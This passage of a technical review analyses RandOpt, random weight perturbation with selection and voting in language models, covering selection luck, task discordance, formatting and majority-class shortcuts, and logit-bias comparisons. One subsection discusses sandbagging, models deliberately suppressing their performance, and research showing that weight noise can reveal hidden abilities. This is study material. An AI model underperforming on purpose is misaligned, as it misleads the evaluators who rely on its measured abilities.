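Any search that keeps the best of many random draws should improve more slowly as the number of draws grows. If the copies' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 5,000 is 3.7 above. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, testing 5,000 copies instead of 1,000 would add only about 1 point (own calculation).

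Gan and Isola also saw gains level off in the largest models. They suggest that further progress may require moving far from the pretrained weights, where improvements may again be too rare to find by guessing.

### Selection luck

Choosing the best of thousands of copies also selects for luck. Suppose 5,000 copies all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each answers 200 questions. The standard error of a copy's score is

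√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points

The best of 5,000 independent scores is on average 3.7 standard errors above the true value, so the best copy would appear to score about 73%, 13 points above its true score of 60%. The 50 best copies would appear on average about 9 points better than they are (own calculations).

This overstates the problem for RandOpt, because every copy answers the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all the scores together and gives no copy an advantage. Questions that every copy gets right, or that every copy gets wrong, cannot affect the ranking. If pᵢ is the share of copies that answer question i correctly, and a copy's answers to different questions vary independently, the variance of a copy's score on n questions is

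Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n²

Suppose that, of the 200 questions, all the copies get 100 right and 60 wrong, and each copy has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. The average score is still 60%, but its standard deviation falls from 3.5 to 1.6 points. The highest-scoring of 5,000 copies would then look about 6 points better than it is, instead of 13 (own calculations).

The formula can't be used to work out how much of the best copy's lead in an actual experiment is luck. Measuring that requires testing the copy on questions that weren't used to select it. When Dufour and colleagues did this with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, the best copy's gain fell from 11 points on the selection examples to 2.4 points on new ones.

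On 200 new puzzles, the original model scored 67.7%, copies with random noise added averaged 69.4%, and the copies selected as the best averaged 69.7%. Selection therefore added only 0.3 points to the 1.7-point gain from noise. Part of that 1.7-point gain could be due to chance, because every copy was compared with the same original score, which may have been unusually low.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* describes a GSM8K search that kept the best 20 of 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models. On average, only a fifth of those 20 still beat the original on new questions. If the noise had made no difference, about half would have beaten it by chance, so for a typical model, most of the 20 were probably slightly worse than the original.

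The same search worked even less well for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or applying a simple rule to the input. For three of them, it found no lasting improvement in any model. High density on a few mathematics tests therefore doesn't imply that random noise can easily produce any desired behaviour.

### Searching for one strong copy

If good copies are common, a smarter search might find an excellent one and make the vote unnecessary. Cendra and colleagues tried Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose what to test next. This method works poorly in billions of dimensions, so they drew 64 random directions and searched only over combinations of those directions and the noise scale σ. For a given σ, each candidate was as far from the original as a typical RandOpt copy.

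They gave Bayesian optimisation 200 candidates and RandOpt 1,000, and kept only the best from each search. The table gives the average percentage-point gain over the original Qwen2.5 model, both on the examples used for selection and on new questions. These averages were calculated for this report from their scores.

| Task and model size | RandOpt, selection | RandOpt, new | Bayesian, selection | Bayesian, new |
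|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5 billion | 8.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 13.6 | 2.4 | 15.6 | 2.9 |
| Countdown, 3 billion | 13.7 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 4.3 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 7.3 | 4.6 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion | 5.3 | −1.2 | 5.8 | −0.6 |

Bayesian optimisation matched or slightly beat RandOpt with a fifth as many candidates. But on new questions, most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and both methods lost much of their apparent gain. On MATH-500, both scored below the original model.

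Random search within the 64 directions did no better than ordinary RandOpt with the same number of candidates, so the directions were not especially good. The advantage came from using earlier scores to guide the search.

Cendra and colleagues then tested all 200 candidates from one GSM8K run on new questions. Candidates with higher selection scores also did better on the new questions, but only up to a selection score of about 80%. As selection scores rose from there to 88%, accuracy on the new questions stayed at about 68%. The selection score was therefore useful for rejecting weak candidates but not for choosing the best of the strong ones. Using 1,000 selection examples instead of 200 raised the results of both the best and the worst runs by more than 2 points.

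On Countdown with the 3-billion-weight model, one run's best candidate solved 34.5% of new puzzles, compared with 15.5% for the original model and an average of about 18% for the other nine runs (own calculation). Its selection score was also much higher than the others', so lucky selection is unlikely to explain the result. Later runs did not find that region of weights again, even when they searched the same 64 directions. Small improvements may be common near a model's original weights while large ones are rare.

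In the 2026 workshop paper *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař draws a similar distinction between how common good copies are and how easy they are to find. He searched for them around the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, using only a few directions within a span of eight. This restricted search did better than an unrestricted one in two of four test windows and worse in the other two, when both used the same number of queries and the winner was chosen before the final test. It looked stronger when he used the test scores to pick the winner, but nobody has those scores when choosing a model to use.

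## Which abilities change and which stay

A randomly perturbed copy of a model that scores higher on one task may be better in general, or it may be better at that task and worse at others. Gan and Isola call the first kind a generalist and the second a specialist. They conclude that most of the copies close to a large pretrained model in weight space are specialists.

### Spectral discordance

To test this, Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbed copies of each model (σ = 0.005) on the seven tasks from their comparison with standard post-training. For each task, they replaced every copy's score with its percentile rank among the 500. They then calculated the correlation between the ranks for every pair of tasks. A correlation of 1 means that two tasks put the copies in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. The spectral discordance is

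D = 1 − (average correlation between two different tasks)

Here is an invented example with five copies and three tasks, where 5 is the best rank.

| Copy | Arithmetic | Algebra | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between arithmetic and algebra is 0.8, and chemistry has a correlation of −0.3 with each of them. The average is 0.07, so D is 0.93 (own calculations). That is close to the value for three unrelated tasks, even though arithmetic and algebra rank the copies almost identically and copy E is best or second best at every task.

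D is 0 when the copies rank in the same order on every task. It can rise above 1, but only slightly when there are many tasks, because three or more rankings can't all be opposites of each other. If the algebra ranking is the reverse of the arithmetic ranking, and the chemistry ranking is the reverse of the algebra ranking, then the chemistry and arithmetic rankings are the same. Gan and Isola prove that the maximum for M tasks is M/(M − 1), which is 1.5 for three tasks and about 1.17 for seven.

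In the Qwen2.5 family, discordance rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola also plotted each copy's seven ranks as a line, and the lines were jagged. When they compressed the ranks to two dimensions and ran K-means, a standard grouping method, the copies fell into clusters with different strengths and weaknesses, such as being good at mathematics but bad at chemistry.

These pictures are weaker evidence than they seem. Seven ranks drawn at random would also make a jagged line. K-means divides any set of points into however many groups the user asks for, even if no gaps separate them.

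### What the ranks leave out

A discordance of 1 means that the tasks are unrelated on average. If two tasks are unrelated, a copy that does well on one is as likely to be in the top half on the other as in the bottom half. A trade-off, where doing well on one task tends to go with doing badly on the rest, would require a value above 1.

Percentile ranks also don't show the size of the differences. Scores of 80.0, 80.1 and 80.2 get the same ranks as scores of 40, 60 and 80. The ranks compare copies with one another, not with the original model, so if all 500 copies beat the original on some task, even the lowest-ranked copy is an improvement.

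The measure also includes every copy, even those that improved on no task. No copy of the smallest model matched the original on GSM8K, so for that model discordance mostly measures how the damage varies between tasks.

This suggests another explanation for the rise with model size. Noise with σ = 0.005 does broad damage to a small model, and the most damaged copies probably do worse on everything, which makes the ranks agree. The same noise does much less damage to a large model. Without the shared damage, the ranks agree less, even if no copy has become a specialist. One could test this by choosing a different σ for each model, so that the noise lowers every model's average accuracy by the same amount.

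### How noisy scores raise discordance

Chance also makes tasks look less related than they are. Even with greedy decoding, a copy's score depends partly on which questions are in the test. A standard formula in statistics describes the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. A test's reliability is the share of the variance between copies' scores that comes from real differences in ability. The formula assumes that luck on one test is independent of luck on the other. It applies to scores, but ranks behave in much the same way.

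Suppose the true correlation between two tasks is 0.8 in both a small model and a large one, and luck adds a standard deviation of 1.5 points to every score. In the small model, the real differences between copies have a standard deviation of 5 points, so each test has a reliability of 25/(25 + 2.25) = 0.92 and the observed correlation is 0.73. The large model tolerates random weight changes better, so the real differences between its copies have a standard deviation of only 1 point. The reliability is then 0.31 and the observed correlation is 0.25. Discordance rises from 0.27 to 0.75, although the copies of the large model are no more specialised (own calculations).

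Reliability can be low. When Cendra and colleagues searched copies of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the best copy's gain shrank from 13.6 points to 2.4 on new Countdown puzzles, and from 7.3 to 4.6 on new GSM8K questions. If the average copy is about as good as the original, the reliabilities are roughly 0.18 and 0.64, and a true correlation of 0.8 between the two tasks would be measured as 0.27 (own calculations). These searches scored copies on only 200 examples, and longer tests would be more reliable.

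Researchers could measure how much of the discordance is real by scoring every copy on two separate sets of questions for each task. The correlation between a task's two sets of scores estimates its reliability, and the formula then gives the true correlation between tasks. Researchers could also use the same data for a more direct test. They could pick the copies that beat the original on one task and fell below it on another in the first set of questions, then check whether those copies do both again in the second set. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* retested its best copies on new questions, but only for one task at a time, so the results can't show a trade-off between tasks.

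For each of 25 combinations of model and task, Zhang and colleagues split the 50 best perturbations at random into two halves and compared the directions in which the halves changed the weights. The halves shared a small set of directions more than chance would predict in all 25 combinations, but they shared an average direction in only 10. By contrast, Dufour and colleagues compared the best perturbations of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown pair by pair and found them no more alike than random ones.

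Both results could be right, because a faint common pattern is nearly impossible to detect by comparing only two vectors with billions of entries. If the pattern is real, perturbations that are good for a task do have something in common. But what they share might help with every task, so the pattern doesn't show that these perturbations are specialists.

### How a flat pretraining loss can hide changes in single tasks

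Scores on individual tasks can change even where the pretraining loss is flat, because that loss averages over many tasks whose slopes can cancel, as Gan and Isola point out. The cancellation also limits how strongly tasks trade off.

Suppose the pretraining loss is the plain average of the losses on M tasks, whose gradients are g₁, g₂ and so on up to g_M. At a minimum of the average, the gradients add up to zero:

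g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M = 0

The gradient gᵢ of the loss on task i can still be large. A small random step changes that loss by about σgᵢᵀε, so some tasks' losses rise and others fall while the average stays nearly constant.

Over many small random steps, the correlation between the changes in two tasks equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients. If the gradients of all M tasks have the same length and cancel exactly, the average correlation is −1/(M − 1), and discordance reaches its maximum (own calculation). With two tasks, this means every gain on one is an equal loss on the other, but with 1,000 tasks the average correlation is only about −0.001. Pretraining covers an enormous variety of text, so a gain in arithmetic need not make chemistry noticeably worse, because the loss can be spread thinly over all the other tasks.

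A task can also make up too little of the text to noticeably change the average loss. If arithmetic problems are a thousandth of the text, a drop of 0.5 in their loss would lower the average by only 0.0005 (own calculation).

Gan and Isola saw something similar in their experiment with one-dimensional signals. They trained one network on a mixture that included straight lines, sine waves and square waves. Given the beginning of a line, the network did not reliably continue it as a line. Small random changes to its weights produced many different continuations, and a few of the 1,000 altered copies followed the line well. The network had learned a compromise between several kinds of signal, and the random changes sometimes moved it towards the right one.

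In language models, the gains may not come from averaging. Most of the models Gan and Isola tested had been post-trained, so their weights probably no longer minimised the pretraining loss. A task score can also depend on things that have little to do with the pretraining loss, such as where the model writes its answer.

### How much of a gain is formatting

Under the GSM8K prompt, the model is supposed to put its final answer after four hash signs. A strict checker marks a correct number wrong if it appears anywhere else. Gan and Isola therefore checked how much of RandOpt's gain came from better formatting. They ran it on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 3,000 perturbations and a vote among the best 50, and compared the results with the original model's answers on all 1,319 test questions. The first and last rows of the table are this report's calculations from their other figures.

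| Original model | RandOpt | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 55.4% |
| Correct number, wrong format | Correct | 19.0% |
| Wrong number | Correct | 12.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12.6% |

About three fifths of the newly correct answers came from fixing the format (own calculation). GRPO also got a large part of its gain this way, so the effect is not unique to random noise.

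The split depends heavily on the checker. The table implies that the original model scored only 56.1%, but Gan and Isola list the same model at 79.8% on GSM8K in their main results. There, RandOpt's total gain is 7.3 points, less than half of the formatting gain in the table (own calculations). The main results probably used a more lenient checker that already accepted many of the badly formatted answers.

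The 12.3% also compares one answer from the original model with a vote among 50 copies, so it doesn't measure better reasoning alone. Voting by itself can raise accuracy, and a single wrong answer doesn't show that the original model couldn't solve the problem.

Gan and Isola accept that many improvements may be shallow. They define a task expert as a copy that does well on the benchmark, and benchmark scores depend on format and style as well as skill. In their image-generation example, some perturbed copies of a model tend to produce bluish pictures, and those copies would count as experts if bluer pictures scored higher.

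### Naming the commonest class

A model can improve its score on the chemistry task, USPTO, without learning any chemistry, because always naming the most common of the ten reaction classes scores 31.9%.

Dufour and colleagues examined the answers of a RandOpt ensemble of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. The original model scored 6.3% and the ensemble 24.9%, but the ensemble named the most common class for 76% of the reactions and did worse than a program that always named it. If those answers were unrelated to the reactions, 31.9% of them would be right, contributing about 24.2 of the ensemble's 24.9 points (own calculation).

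Selection makes this outcome likely. Among thousands of perturbed copies, some will happen to favour the most common class, and these score high on the 200 selection examples. The same class is common in the test, so the gain carries over to new questions, and testing on them can't detect the problem.

The same thing may have happened with other training methods. In Gan and Isola's results for the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, PPO, GRPO and ES all scored between 31.2% and 32.0% on USPTO. Three different methods would be unlikely to give scores so close to 31.9% on two models unless the models had mostly learned to name the same class.

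Balanced accuracy is a better measure for this task. It averages the accuracy for each class, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 10% when there are ten classes. Yoshihara and Hamade used it to test perturbed Qwen2.5 models, and at least one type of ensemble built from the smallest model scored exactly 10%.

Larger models can do better. In tests by Dufour and colleagues, an ensemble of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 39.4%, with a balanced accuracy of 29.7%. A model that always named the same class could not get either score, so this ensemble must have recognised some of the reactions.

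### Deliberately suppressed performance

Noise could also improve a model by disrupting something that was holding it back. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model performs below its true ability, whether strategically or because of how it was trained. Tice and others found that adding noise to the weights of such models can reveal their hidden abilities. Gan and Isola cite this work but give three reasons why this effect probably doesn't explain their own results.

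RandOpt also works on the base version of OLMo-3-7B, raising its score from 9.8% to 30.2% on Countdown and from 31.3% to 59.3% on MATH-500. The model's developers published its training data and methods, which show no deliberate attempt to suppress its performance.

The RandOpt paper also notes that people usually associate sandbagging with larger models, while RandOpt improves small ones too. The GSM8K score of the smallest Qwen2.5 model rose from 39.9% to 54.1%. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 61.2%, but its table lists that as the result for ES with voting.) This is good evidence against strategic underperformance, which a model this small is unlikely to be capable of, but weaker evidence against suppression caused by training, which needs no strategy.

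Finally, they argue that if a model was able to answer correctly and only sometimes didn't, a vote among many of its own answers should recover the right ones. In their tests, such a vote usually helped less than RandOpt. But the vote would also fail if the model was able to answer correctly but consistently didn't, because most of its votes would be wrong.

Together, these arguments make deliberate suppression unlikely as a general explanation. A model can still have latent abilities, which it has but does not reliably show. On 19.0% of the GSM8K questions, for example, the original model found the right number, and its only error was not putting it in the right place.

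## Whether the gains need changed weights

RandOpt changes a model's weights at random, keeps the copies that score best and combines their answers by vote. Its gains could come from any of these steps. Gan and Isola attribute them to the changed weights, and describe the vote as combining the "complementary expertise" of different copies. In October 2026, Dufour and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the selection and the vote while shrinking the random change until the weights no longer changed.

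### From the whole network to the logits

A language model passes text through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's numbers separately. Both add their results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last block, the model turns this list into logits.

Dufour and colleagues first tested OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown. The original model solved 66.6% of the puzzles, and a vote among 50 copies with noise in every weight solved 90.8%. Adding noise to any single block still produced much of this gain, and later blocks worked best. With noise only in the last block, the vote was 0.9 to 2.5 points more accurate on the four mathematics tasks than with noise everywhere, but 1.3 to 2.2 points less accurate on programming, story ordering and chemistry. However,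 the last block got more noise per weight, with σ of at least 0.002, compared with 0.001 for the whole network.

They then added noise to only one component of the first block, such as a single matrix. For every component they tried, this produced at least 85% of the full gain on Countdown, or an accuracy of at least 87% (own calculation). Noise in the matrices that write directly into the residual stream produced the full gain. The gain was smallest for the query and key matrices, which only affect how much the model attends to each earlier token.

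Smaller models gave similar results on Countdown. With the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, noise in the whole first block raised accuracy by 40.3 points from a baseline of 13.7%. Noise in a single component raised it by 27.5 to 39.9 points, depending on the component. The smallest gain came from the key biases, a short list of numbers that the block adds to the output of one matrix. Random changes to so few numbers seem unlikely to create varied experts at arithmetic, so most of this gain probably comes from the vote.

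Finally, they left the whole network unchanged and altered only its logits:

ℓ′ = ℓ + sη

Here ℓ is the list of logits, η is a list of random numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, one for each token in the vocabulary, and s sets the size of the bias. Each voter, or member, has its own η and uses the same η for every token of every answer. The voter always picks the token with the highest biased logit.

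Biasing the logits solved 90.7% of the Countdown puzzles, about the same as adding noise to every weight. On GSM8K it reached 91.9%, compared with 89.8% for weight noise and 87.5% for the original model. The largest difference was on MATH-500, where biasing the logits raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3% and weight noise raised it to 74.7%. Both searches used 1,000 members. With 5,000 members, the weight-noise search reached 80.7%, which nearly closed the gap.

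### How a fixed bias changes an answer

Suppose a model is asked how many pens Mia has left after she buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives 2 away (the numbers are invented). It has written "3 × 4 = 12, and 12", and the next token will be a plus or a minus sign. The plus sign has a logit of 5.0 and the minus sign 4.6, so the model adds and answers 14. One member's bias lowers the plus sign's logit by 0.4 and raises the minus sign's by 0.3. The minus sign now has the higher logit, 4.9 against 4.6, so the member subtracts and answers 10, which is correct.

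The same bias favours the minus sign by 0.7 in all the other questions. It doesn't change the answer where the plus sign leads by 2, but it spoils an addition problem where the plus sign leads by only 0.5. The member is therefore useful for a task if it corrects more answers than it spoils, and testing it on 200 examples gives an estimate of this.

Voting alone would not correct the answer about the pens. With s = 0.5, about 29% of random biases reverse a lead of 0.4 (own calculation), so most members would still answer 14. Selection could change the majority by keeping mostly members that favour the minus sign.

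A vote can help without any selection when several routes lead to the same answer. Suppose the model's most likely first step leads to a wrong answer, and random members take it 40% of the time. They take each of three other first steps 20% of the time, and all three lead to the right answer. The original model always gets the question wrong, but a vote among 50 members gets it right about 90% of the time (own calculation).

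### Perturb, select and vote

Dufour and colleagues call the general method "perturb-select-vote" and compare it with three older ways of getting better answers from an unchanged model. All three use temperature sampling, which divides the logits by a temperature T and draws each token at random according to the resulting probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

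| Method | What varies | How long a random draw lasts | How the method chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sampling | Choice of token | One token | Gives a single answer |
| Self-consistency | Choice of token | One token | Takes the most common answer |
| Best-of-N | Choice of token | One token | A checker picks the best answer to each question |
| RandOpt | Weights | Every question | Picks the best members once, then takes a vote |
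| Biased logits | Logits | Every question | Picks the best members once, then takes a vote |

Selecting members in advance works only if their random changes last from one question to the next. Temperature sampling makes fresh random draws for every answer, so even if the fifth answers to 200 examples were right unusually often, that would be no reason to trust the fifth answer to a new question. A member with a fixed bias or fixed weights keeps the same change for every question, so its score on the examples can help predict its score on new questions.

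Otherwise the two kinds of randomness are closely related. If the noise on the logits is new for every token and follows a roughly bell-shaped Gumbel distribution, then taking the top token is exactly the same as temperature sampling, with the noise scale as the temperature. When two tokens are close, Gaussian noise of size s acts roughly like a temperature of 0.83s, but it is much less likely to put a token that is far behind on top. With s = 2, the value for OLMo in the first experiments, a token whose logit is 10 lower comes out on top about once in 4,900 tries, compared with once in 410 at the matching temperature (own calculations).

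Keeping the same bias throughout an answer can help or hurt. In an example from Dufour and colleagues, a model chooses twice between tokens A and B. The right answer is A followed by B, and the right token leads by 0.4 each time. With new Gumbel noise for each choice, 36% of members get AB, which makes it the most common answer. With a fixed bias, only 20% do, because a member biased towards one token tends to choose it twice. AA and BB get 40% each, so the vote fails. But if the right answer were AA, with A ahead both times, the fixed bias would produce it 60% of the time, compared with 36% for new noise.

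### The matched comparison

The first experiments used different answer lengths and search sizes from the original study, so Dufour and colleagues repeated the comparison using Gan and Isola's released code, with 5,000 members and 50 voters for both methods. They also tested self-consistency with 50 answers at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives the percentage scores for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Original | Weight noise | Biased logits | Sampling with a vote |
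|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| MBPP | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| ROCStories | 64.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| USPTO | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

Across four models and seven tasks, weight noise and biased logits were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 cases. Biased logits did better on Countdown with two Qwen2.5 models, by 7.2 and 3.6 points, and on GSM8K with one, by 2.1 points. Weight noise did better on ROCStories with two Qwen2.5 models, by 1.7 and 0.7 points, and on USPTO with OLMo, by 2.8 points.

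The two methods could still differ where their scores were indistinguishable. For the smallest model on MATH-500, the uncertainty range runs from a 3.7-point advantage for weight noise to a 4-point advantage for biased logits. These ranges account only for chance in the choice of test questions, and repeating the random searches would add more variation. Three of the 22 cases provide no evidence either way, because both methods scored exactly what a model gets by always naming the most common class of chemical reaction. Even so, the mathematics results make a large advantage from changing the weights unlikely.

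Dufour and colleagues also combined weight noise with logit biases. If weight noise added a useful kind of variety that logit biases lack, using both should beat using either alone. In nine of twelve pairs of model and task, the mixture did no better than the better single method. As a control, they combined two logit biases. The mixture beat both the single methods and this control only on MATH-500 with the 7-billion-weight model, where it led the control by one question out of 300.

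### What sampling and voting achieve alone

Ordinary sampling with a vote, which needs no search, beat RandOpt in 11 of the 16 mathematics comparisons but lost in 10 of the 12 comparisons on the other three tasks (own counts). So for competent models on mathematics, varied answers and a vote are enough to explain most of RandOpt's gain.

This contradicts Gan and Isola's own results, in which sampling with a vote was usually weaker than RandOpt. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, they list 66.8% for sampling with a vote, while Dufour and colleagues got 92.0%. For the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the two figures are 12.8% and 56.1%. The cause is unclear, but it may be the temperature, since a vote adds nothing if the temperature is so low that all 50 answers are the same. The disagreement matters because the low figures made RandOpt look much better than a vote from a single set of weights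 and helped support the argument that RandOpt does more than recover answers the model could already give.

Selection matters more when a model is weak. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, sampling with a vote solved 24.9% of the puzzles, compared with 33.2% for weight noise and 40.4% for biased logits. On the MBPP programming tasks with the smallest model, sampling with a vote scored 11.8%, far below the original model's 27.0%. A weak model's random answers are often too poor for voting to correct, and selection removes members that would make the vote less accurate.

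Part of this weakness comes from using a temperature of 0.7 for every model. In the earlier Countdown experiments with the 1.5-billion-weight model, sampling with a vote reached 34.3% at its best temperature, 0.12, compared with 37.4% for weight noise. A well-chosen temperature would therefore close much of the gap, although Dufour and colleagues found this one by looking at the test results, which isn't possible in practice. Sampling also differs from the weight-noise method in two ways, because it lacks both selection and lasting random changes. A vote among 50 unselected noisy copies would separate the effects of these two differences.

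Other experiments also suggest that the gains come from the vote. When Cendra and colleagues searched 1,000 noisy copies of the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the best copy solved 18.9% of new Countdown puzzles, while a vote among the best 20 solved 50.1%. In their exceptional run with Bayesian optimisation, the best copy was 13 points ahead of the best copy from the next run, but the votes from the two runs differed by only about 2 points.

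### Small weight changes as shifts in the logits

If weight noise and biased logits give such similar results, weight noise may work mainly by shifting the logits. Let D be the lead of one token over another, that is, the difference between their logits. For a small random change to the weights,

D(θ + σε) ≈ D(θ) + σ∇Dᵀε

where ∇D lists how fast the lead changes with each weight. As with the slope of the loss, the last term is a normal random number with mean zero. Its standard deviation is σ‖∇D‖, so the chance that noise reverses the choice is about Φ(−D/(σ‖∇D‖)). If the lead is 0.4, ‖∇D‖ is 400 and σ is 0.001, for example, the chance is 16% (invented numbers, own calculation).

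The same approximation for all the logits at once is

ℓ(x; θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(x; θ) + σJ(x)ε

where x is the text so far and J(x) is a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each weight. This also suggests why noise in one component can be enough. If a matrix that writes into the residual stream receives the input a, adding noise Δ to the matrix adds Δa to the stream, and later steps carry this change through to the logits. Noise elsewhere in the block takes a longer path to the same place.

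Dufour and colleagues tested the approximation on Countdown prompts followed by the original OLMo model's answers. They found the positions where weight noise changed the top token and checked how often the formula predicted the same new token.

| Noise scale σ | Share of changed tokens predicted |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
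| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The approximation works well at σ = 0.001, the noise scale in their first experiments. But RandOpt and the matched comparison used scales of up to 0.003 (Zhang and colleagues list 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 for RandOpt), and Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005. Linear interpolation between the measured points puts agreement at about 62% at 0.003 and 36% at 0.005 (own calculations), so the approximation fails to predict most of the changed tokens at the scale of the density measurements. Those measurements also used Qwen2.5 models, for which nobody has published this test. The largest of these models tolerate more noise, so the approximation could hold at larger scales for them.

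The test also uses text fixed in advance. When a model writes its own answer, one different token can change everything that follows, and small errors in the approximation can grow.

Even a perfect match would not show that weight noise is equivalent to a fixed bias, because J(x) depends on the text. The same weight change could favour the minus sign in subtraction problems and the plus sign in addition problems, which a fixed bias could not do. A model with such a change would be an expert. Sufficiently small changes from ordinary training also shift the logits to first order, and a model can learn something useful through them. The formula therefore describes how weight noise reaches the output but does not rule out experts. The evidence that changed weights are unnecessary comes from the votes with biased logits.

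### The test on images

Dufour and colleagues also looked for experts near the weights of DINOv3, an image model with 6.7 billion weights. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. To classify pictures, researchers usually leave the model unchanged and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a score for each class from the features.

In one version of the test, they added noise to the image model's weights and trained a new probe for each copy. In the other, they kept the model and a single probe fixed and added a random bias to each class score. In both, they picked the 10 members that did best on a validation set and took a vote among them. They tested on three datasets: ImageNet, a general collection of labelled pictures; FMoW, a set of satellite images; and Waterbirds, where the background often suggests the wrong kind of bird. For the last two,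 the score is the accuracy in the region or group where the classifier does worst.

| Dataset | Original score | Weight noise | Biased class scores | Frequency correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | not tested |
| FMoW | 35.1 | +1.0 | +6.2 | +3.7 |
| Waterbirds | 78.9 | +0.3 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

The frequency correction uses no randomness. It adds this bias to the score of each class c:

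log(true share of c) − log(predicted share of c)

If 20% of the pictures belong to a class but the classifier predicts it for only 10%, the correction raises the class's score by log 2, or about 0.69 (own calculation). This correction gave all of the gain from biased class scores on Waterbirds and more than half of it on FMoW. The biased scores therefore seem to help mainly by correcting how often the classifier predicts each class.

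The image results are evidence against the idea that every large pretrained model has useful experts near its weights, but they are weaker evidence about language models. A newly trained probe can compensate for many changes in the features, so noise has less effect, good or bad. An image classifier also gives one label instead of writing a long answer, so voting can't benefit from different ways of reaching the same answer.

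Gan and Isola got a large gain on questions about pictures, where RandOpt raised a Qwen2.5 vision-language model's score from 56.6% to 69.0%. But they added noise only to the model's language part, so voting over varied answers could explain this gain too.

### Gains in a single answer

Dufour and colleagues show that RandOpt's gains do not require experts in weight space, but they do not claim that no such experts exist. Voting can't explain solution density, which concerns single copies that each give one answer. Their language experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights, while the highest densities come from a model with 32 billion.

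One of their results is a reason for caution about density. When they added noise to a single matrix in OLMo's first block, such as the query or value matrix, 92% to 98% of the copies beat the original on the 200 selection examples. Random changes to one matrix are unlikely to produce experts nearly every time. It is more likely that the original happened to do badly on near-ties in those examples, or that almost any disturbance removes some habitual error. A direct test would measure what share of random logit biases improve a single answer by each margin, and compare that share with the density for weight noise.

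The best evidence that changed weights can help without a vote comes from Zhang and colleagues, who merged many good perturbations into one model. With one answer per puzzle, their merged version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 42.3% of Countdown puzzles, compared with 10.8% for the original. The merged 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model solved 36.9%, up from 10.0%. These gains are too large to be luck, but they could come from a change in how the model writes its answers, and a carefully combined logit bias might produce the same gains. The paper doesn't test this, as it came out in May 2026, five months before the experiments with biased logits.

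Gan and Isola do not appear to have published a reply to the challenge, although Dufour and colleagues thank Isola for feedback on their work. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* post came out in July, before the challenge. Its loop of search and distillation also improves a model's single answers, but the loop could instead use solutions from members with biased logits. If those solutions worked equally well, the changed weights would add nothing there either.

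*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* suggests that the experts are real but are states the unchanged network can already enter, which is a position between the two sides. Its main experiment kept all the original weights fixed, trained one list of numbers per layer, and added it to the network's internal activity in the same way for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks with labelled answers, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, which trains adjustments to the weights, reached 74.5%.

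In this view, random weight noise sometimes pushes a model into a useful state, and should do so more often when a wider range of pushes works. The researchers measured this range for nine behaviours by stretching and rotating the trained push until it stopped working. They then searched for the same behaviours with random weight noise. In the quarter of cases with the narrowest ranges, the search never found a copy that still improved on new inputs. In the widest quarter, it found one 17% of the time. The trend fits the explanation, although the search usually failed even when the range was wide.

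## How a few dozen random trials can steer billions of weights

RandOpt draws all its perturbations around one fixed set of weights. Evolution strategies (ES) instead take many small steps, using a new batch of perturbations to choose each step. Batches of about 30 are enough to train language models with billions of weights, even though 30 trials give almost no information about the slope in most directions.

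### The update

Researchers call the current model the parent. Each ES update has four steps:

1. Draw N random perturbations and make N copies of the parent, with weights θ + σεᵢ.
2. Test every copy on the same questions and give it a reward Rᵢ, such as its share of correct answers.
3. Turn the rewards into z-scores Zᵢ by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Move the parent's weights by the average of the perturbations, each weighted by its z-score:

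Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

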